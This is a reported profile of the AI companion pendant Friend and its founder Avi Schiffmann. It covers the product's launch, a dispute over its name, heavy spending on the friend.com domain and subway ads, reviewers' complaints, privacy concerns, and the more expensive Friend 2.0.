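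The idea was at least as old as the Tokyo trip, though he may well have felt that way there. In December 2023, The Harvard Crimson described Tab in a headline as a "wearable mom". In the Founders Newsletter interview, from around January 2024, Schiffmann said that "Tab is not an assistant, period." He called it a friend that could become a creative partner, life coach or therapist, and said he had no plans to connect it to email any time soon. The trip probably helped him decide which of these roles mattered most.

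Schiffmann also had business reasons to change course. Rewind was selling a similar pendant for a tenth of the price. Humane, a San Francisco company that had raised $240 million, released a wearable assistant that reviewers panned, and by the summer of 2024 the company was reportedly looking for a buyer. Schiffmann told GeekWire that Humane was right to make AI easier to talk to, but that the use for such a device was "a Friend, not an assistant".

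A companion is also easier to get right than an assistant, which can make you miss a meeting by giving you the wrong time. Schiffmann expected less of a companion's replies. He told Roytburg that sometimes what mattered was having something to talk to that would "vaguely say something relevant".

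## What has he built and sold at Friend?

Friend's main product is a pendant that listens to its wearer and replies as an AI companion. By late 2025 Schiffmann said he had sold about 5,000 of them. He had also spent almost $1.9 million on the web address friend.com and $1 million on New York subway ads. Together these cost several times what customers had paid him. Early reviewers found that the pendant often misheard them and gave few useful replies. In July 2026 he released a second version that speaks aloud and costs nearly twice as much.

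### How the first pendant worked

Schiffmann began taking pre-orders on July 30, 2024, at $99 each. His launch video showed young people talking to their pendants and smiling at the texts they got back. It had 23.7 million views on X within two weeks, Roytburg reported, and viewers called it everything from a "horror movie" to a "genius" answer to loneliness.

The pendant works much like Tab. It sends sound through the wearer's iPhone to a language model, which replies by text. The wearer can press the pendant to speak to it directly, but the model also comments unprompted. According to The Washington Times (2024), the pendant listens whenever it is connected by Bluetooth.

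The software also saves details as "memories" so the companion can bring them up later. The app shows these memories as a graph, and the wearer can delete them. A CNN reporter told her pendant that she had interviewed Schiffmann, and days later it asked how the story was going (Duffy, in *How this tiny device became a symbol for the backlash against AI*).

Accounts of where the memories are kept have changed. At the launch, MacRumors' *New 'Friend' Necklace Offers AI Companionship* (2024) reported that they stayed on the necklace and nothing went to cloud servers. But if the model ran on remote servers, the wearer's words had to be sent there for it to write a reply. In October 2025 Schiffmann called the pendant "a living YubiKey", after a small device people use to log in to accounts. He said the pendant holds the encryption key, so nobody can read the data without it. Smashing the pendant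 would then work like deleting the data, though anyone who lost their pendant would presumably lose the memories too. The key protects only stored data, since the model has to read the wearer's words to answer them.

### A quarrel over the name

Twelve hours after the launch, the entrepreneur Nik Shevchenko posted a 32-second rap accusing Schiffmann of stealing his idea. Shevchenko was already selling an AI necklace called Friend, as a $49 kit with designs that anyone could copy. In 404 Media's *AI Companion Device Releases Diss Track Against ‘Friend’*, he said his team had picked the name at a hackathon, with an hour to decide and about 20 people calling out suggestions. Schiffmann replied that he had chosen the name first and that someone had told Shevchenko about it.

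Schiffmann produced a text message from January 25, 2024, with a Friend logo and the words "renamed Tab", and a receipt for the domain dated February 6. Shevchenko's necklace came out in March or April, so Schiffmann almost certainly didn't take the name from him. But nothing Schiffmann produced shows that Shevchenko copied the name, and two people could easily have thought of calling a companion Friend independently.

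In the same exchange, Schiffmann said he had started work on Tab in May 2023, about four months later than the date he gave GeekWire around the same time.

He had faced a similar accusation before. 404 Media reported that in 2022, volunteers on Reddit who tracked COVID-19 cases said he had taken their data for nCoV2019.live without proper credit and made thousands of dollars from it. He denied failing to credit them.

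### Late delivery

Schiffmann planned to ship the first pendants in January 2025, but that month he moved the date to the third quarter. EMARKETER's *Friend delays flagship wearable, shifts focus away from web chatbots* (Harmon, 2025) reports that he said he still had refinements to make, and that a company can start manufacturing electronics only when the design is 95% done. He also closed a chatbot on the company's website. The article quotes him as saying that "millions" had tried it, but that "digital chatbots and embodied companions" don't mix.

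The pendants began reaching customers in the summer of 2025, about half a year late. By then the price had risen to $129.

### Where the money went

Schiffmann made his largest purchase, the domain friend.com, nearly six months before anyone could order a Friend. He gave 404 Media a receipt for $1,887,843, according to *AI ‘Friend’ Company Spent $1.8 Million and Most of Its Funds*. Most reports round this down to $1.8 million, or 72% of the roughly $2.5 million he had raised by the launch, but the exact price is closer to 76%. The share may have been higher when he paid, because the total reported early in 2024 was only $1.9 million.

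Schiffmann first said he bought the domain for publicity, then told Roytburg that the true answer was that the name "keeps the artwork consistent". In April 2025 he gave a business reason, which became the title of an interview, *The only real moat that exists is consumer mindshare* (David, 2025). A moat is an advantage that competitors can't easily copy. The argument has some force, since any company can connect a microphone to someone else's language model, and Shevchenko was giving away instructions for doing it. But being well known helps a company only if the people who know it buy something. A good domain also keeps some resale value.

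Schiffmann told Roytburg (2025), in *People destroyed the ‘friend.com’ AI necklace ads with graffiti*, that by October 2025 he had sold about 3,000 pendants, shipped 1,000 and taken in roughly $348,000. The figures are consistent, since they average about $116 per pendant, between the $99 pre-order price and the later price of $129. He admitted that the customers still waiting were upset.

Other figures from the same months are harder to reconcile. Gizmodo's *Embattled AI Startup ‘Friend’ Pivots to Website* reports that he told investors in late September that 434 people had activated a pendant, meaning they had sent it at least one message. It also quotes him posting that the total was now "closer to 1,000". Protos' *Friend AI spent millions on mimicking friendship* put sales at around 1,000, possibly by counting pendants shipped as pendants sold.

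| Date | Pendants | Total raised | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late September 2025 | 434 activated | Not given | Gizmodo |
| October 1 | About 3,000 sold, 1,000 shipped | About $7 million | Roytburg |
| October | About 1,000 sold | Close to $8 million | Protos |
| Late 2025 | About 5,000 sold | $10 million | Duffy |

The investors included the venture firms Pace Capital and Caffeinated Capital, and Anatoly Yakovenko and Raj Gokal, who founded the cryptocurrency network Solana.

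### The subway campaign

Schiffmann, who had refused to put ads on his COVID-19 tracker in 2020, became one of the New York subway's biggest advertisers in late September 2025. He bought more than 11,000 ads in subway cars, 1,000 platform posters and 130 urban panels, according to Dupré (2025) in *Bad Friends*. Outfront, the agency that handled the ads, called this the biggest subway campaign of the year. The posters were mostly white, with a picture of the pendant and a line such as "I'll never bail on dinner plans."

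The campaign cost $1 million, nearly three times what the company had earned from pendants. Friend would have to sell about 7,750 more pendants at $129 to earn that back, even if they cost nothing to make. Schiffmann also posted that he had spent $500,000 on ads in Los Angeles, and Protos put the cost of an earlier commercial at $250,000. Together with the domain, this spending comes to more than $3.6 million, about half of what he had raised by October and over ten times his revenue. He told Roytburg, "I don't have that much money left."

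Within days, people were tearing the posters down or writing on them. One person wrote "AI is not your friend," and another wrote "Talk to a neighbor." Schiffmann said this was the plan. He told Adweek that he knew New Yorkers hated AI and had left a lot of white space so they would "socially comment on the topic". The Nation (2025) treated his explanation as spin.

His explanation is partly believable. He gave it within about a week of the campaign's start, and a large blank poster is an obvious place to write. But he told Roytburg that he "wasn't sure it would happen", so he seems to have hoped for graffiti without counting on it.

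The explanation also fits how he talked about the company before it had customers. In August 2024, while asking investors to fund Friend, he called it an "art project first, real product second". Calling it art let him enjoy criticism as part of the work, and he said people's reactions were "a big window into their soul". People who had paid $129 and were waiting for delivery probably cared more about the product than the art. By October 2025 he was complaining that people didn't understand that "it's a real product".

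In November he went to a protest against Friend in Washington Square Park and signed a makeshift contract promising not to sell the company to a big technology firm. He told Duffy that nobody had made an offer and that he would refuse one. He also said OpenAI would have been wise to come to him instead of hiring the former Apple designer Jony Ive to work on devices.

The ads certainly made Friend better known, but it is less clear that they sold pendants. In October, nine months after saying that chatbots and pendants didn't mix, Schiffmann put a free chatbot back on the website. He soon claimed 200,000 users, and replied with an obscenity when Gizmodo asked for details. When someone objected that he had only typed "Hi" and wasn't a user, Schiffmann answered, "You have created a friend and have made a memory." By that definition, the figure includes people who tried the site once.

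Pendant sales rose by about 2,000 between October and the end of the year, if his figures are right. Even if the subway ads produced all of those sales, the ads cost $500 for each $129 pendant sold.

### What reviewers found

In 2024 Schiffmann told Roytburg that Friend would be best for someone whose girlfriend broke up with him while he was wearing it, because he would pay anything to talk to a friend who had been there. A year later, Roytburg's relationship ended over the phone while she was wearing one. The pendant texted her that it was getting "so many wild fragments" and asked her to explain what had happened.

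Roytburg wore the pendant for two weeks for her review, *I tried the viral AI 'Friend' necklace everyone's talking about* (2025). She often had to put her lips against it and repeat herself, and replies usually took seven to ten seconds. At Schiffmann's 2024 demonstration, they had taken ten to twenty seconds, and he had promised to make them faster. The pendant couldn't tell whether she was talking to it or to someone else, and it once forgot her name. It sometimes got things right. At a comedy show it complimented the comic's "crowdwork", and when she mentioned "that Irish guy", who had harassed her in a bar, it recognized who she meant.

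Schiffmann didn't dispute any of the faults she listed. His answer to nearly all of them was "We're working on it."

The personality was harder to fix than the hearing, because reviewers wanted different things. Wired's testers, who reviewed the device under the headline "I Hate My Friend", had an earlier version that called their meetings boring and made fun of them. Schiffmann had modeled its personality on himself. After complaints he "lobotomized" it and said he had realized that "not everyone wants to be my friend". Roytburg got the milder version but would have preferred the rude one. Duffy found hers agreeable but not very helpful. It couldn't look anything up online, so it had little to offer when she asked for travel tips.

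### Objections and his replies

People most often object to the microphone. Schiffmann says the pendant isn't really recording, because the sound is "for an AI, not for a human". He says it stops listening when the phone disconnects or the wearer closes the app, and in 2024 he said it kept no audio or transcripts, according to Xataka On's *Friend Is an AI Wearable That Listens to You 24/7*. He told Duffy he had his own reasons for protecting users' data, since he didn't want to be subpoenaed if someone committed a murder while wearing a Friend.

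As with Tab, those answers do little to protect the people nearby. Even if the company discards the audio, a memory can still contain what those people said, and they can't delete it. Duffy felt uncomfortable wearing hers around people who hadn't agreed to it.

The terms of service give the company more rights than his description of the product suggests. They require buyers to give up jury trials and class actions and take disputes to arbitration in San Francisco. The terms also let the company collect audio, video, facial and voice data, although the pendant has no camera, and use that data to train AI. Schiffmann told Roytburg that the terms were "a bit extreme" on purpose, so that his three-person team wouldn't have to keep editing them. He said the company wasn't training models on user data, but added that "we're not doing it yet".

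He also said he avoided selling in Europe because of its regulations, although *Friend Is Back With a New AI Pendant* (Wright, 2026) lists Paris among the cities where Friend advertised. He expected someone to sue him eventually and thought it would "be really cool to see".

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who directs a center for responsible technology at Brown University, compared Friend to the radium necklaces that jewelers sold as wellness accessories in the early 20th century, before the danger was clear. He said companies were rushing "intimacy machines" into people's lives "with no evidence they're safe, or even helpful".

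Schiffmann replies that people use Friend and like it. He told Duffy about a user who went back to developing video games, a hobby others had bullied him for as a child. He accepted that some people might replace human friends with an AI, but thought the benefits "significantly outweigh" the drawbacks because a companion could give people confidence or calm them down after an argument. He told Roytburg that the median user sent 238 messages a day, about one every four minutes for 16 hours.

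That figure probably leaves out people who tried the pendant once and stopped. Even if it is right, it measures use, not benefit. Someone who messages a pendant 238 times a day might be less lonely, or might be calling their friends less often, as critics fear. Schiffmann doesn't seem to have compared buyers with similar people who were still waiting for their pendants, though the company's shipping delays would have made such a study fairly easy.

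### Friend 2.0

Heavy use was also a problem for the company because customers paid once, but every message cost money to process. Schiffmann said in October 2025 that it cost him "an unfathomable amount of money if you actually use the product". Friend 2.0, which he released on July 30, 2026, costs $249. Its memories last 30 days unless the owner pays $9.99 a month, according to *Friend’s AI pendant returns with a speaker, at double the price* (Popa, 2026). The device and two years of full memory would cost about $490.

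The main new feature is a speaker, so the companion can answer aloud. The pendant gets a random voice and personality during setup, and the owner can't change either or rename it, according to The Gadgeteer's *Friend AI Pendant Gets a Voice, and the Price Jumps to $249* (2026). This makes setup a little more like meeting a person, but someone could pay $249 for a companion they dislike.

On its website, the company now pledges that no Friend will receive an update "intended to erase its identity" or fundamentally change who it has become. The pledge reflects views Schiffmann has voiced for years. In 2024 he thought language models could become "genuinely sentient" very soon, and compared talking to a Friend to talking to God. In late 2025 he told Duffy that AI systems were "digital beings" and that people would one day champion their rights. Microsoft AI chief Mustafa Suleyman has argued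 that talking about AI models as if they were conscious is dangerous and distracts from human safety. Schiffmann called that view "outdated". He has also described Friend more modestly, as a living journal, in an interview that a reporter recounted on WNYC's *Do You Need an AI 'Friend?'*.

His actions have not always matched the pledge. The 2025 update that he called a lobotomy is the kind of change the pledge rules out. He has also promoted smashing a pendant with a hammer as a way to protect privacy, which would be alarming if the pendant contained a being with rights.

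The wording also allows other losses. A companion whose owner stops paying will forget anything older than 30 days, and Engadget's *That AI wearable you don't like just got worse* (2026) suggested that a friend that forgets might be worse than one with a monthly fee. Friend also depends on Google's Gemini models. If Google retired the model behind a companion, Friend would have to move the companion to another model, and its manner might change even though nobody intended to erase anything.

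It is hard to tell how seriously Schiffmann means any of this. He told Wired at the relaunch, "Reality is so over; everything is ironic now." In the months before the relaunch, he posted videos of customers. In one, a woman has a seizure on camera and says in the hospital that she had worried about her Friend.

He doesn't seem to have published sales figures for the new version. He had hoped to sell pendants in stores during 2026, but at the relaunch The Gadgeteer listed only Friend's own website as a seller.
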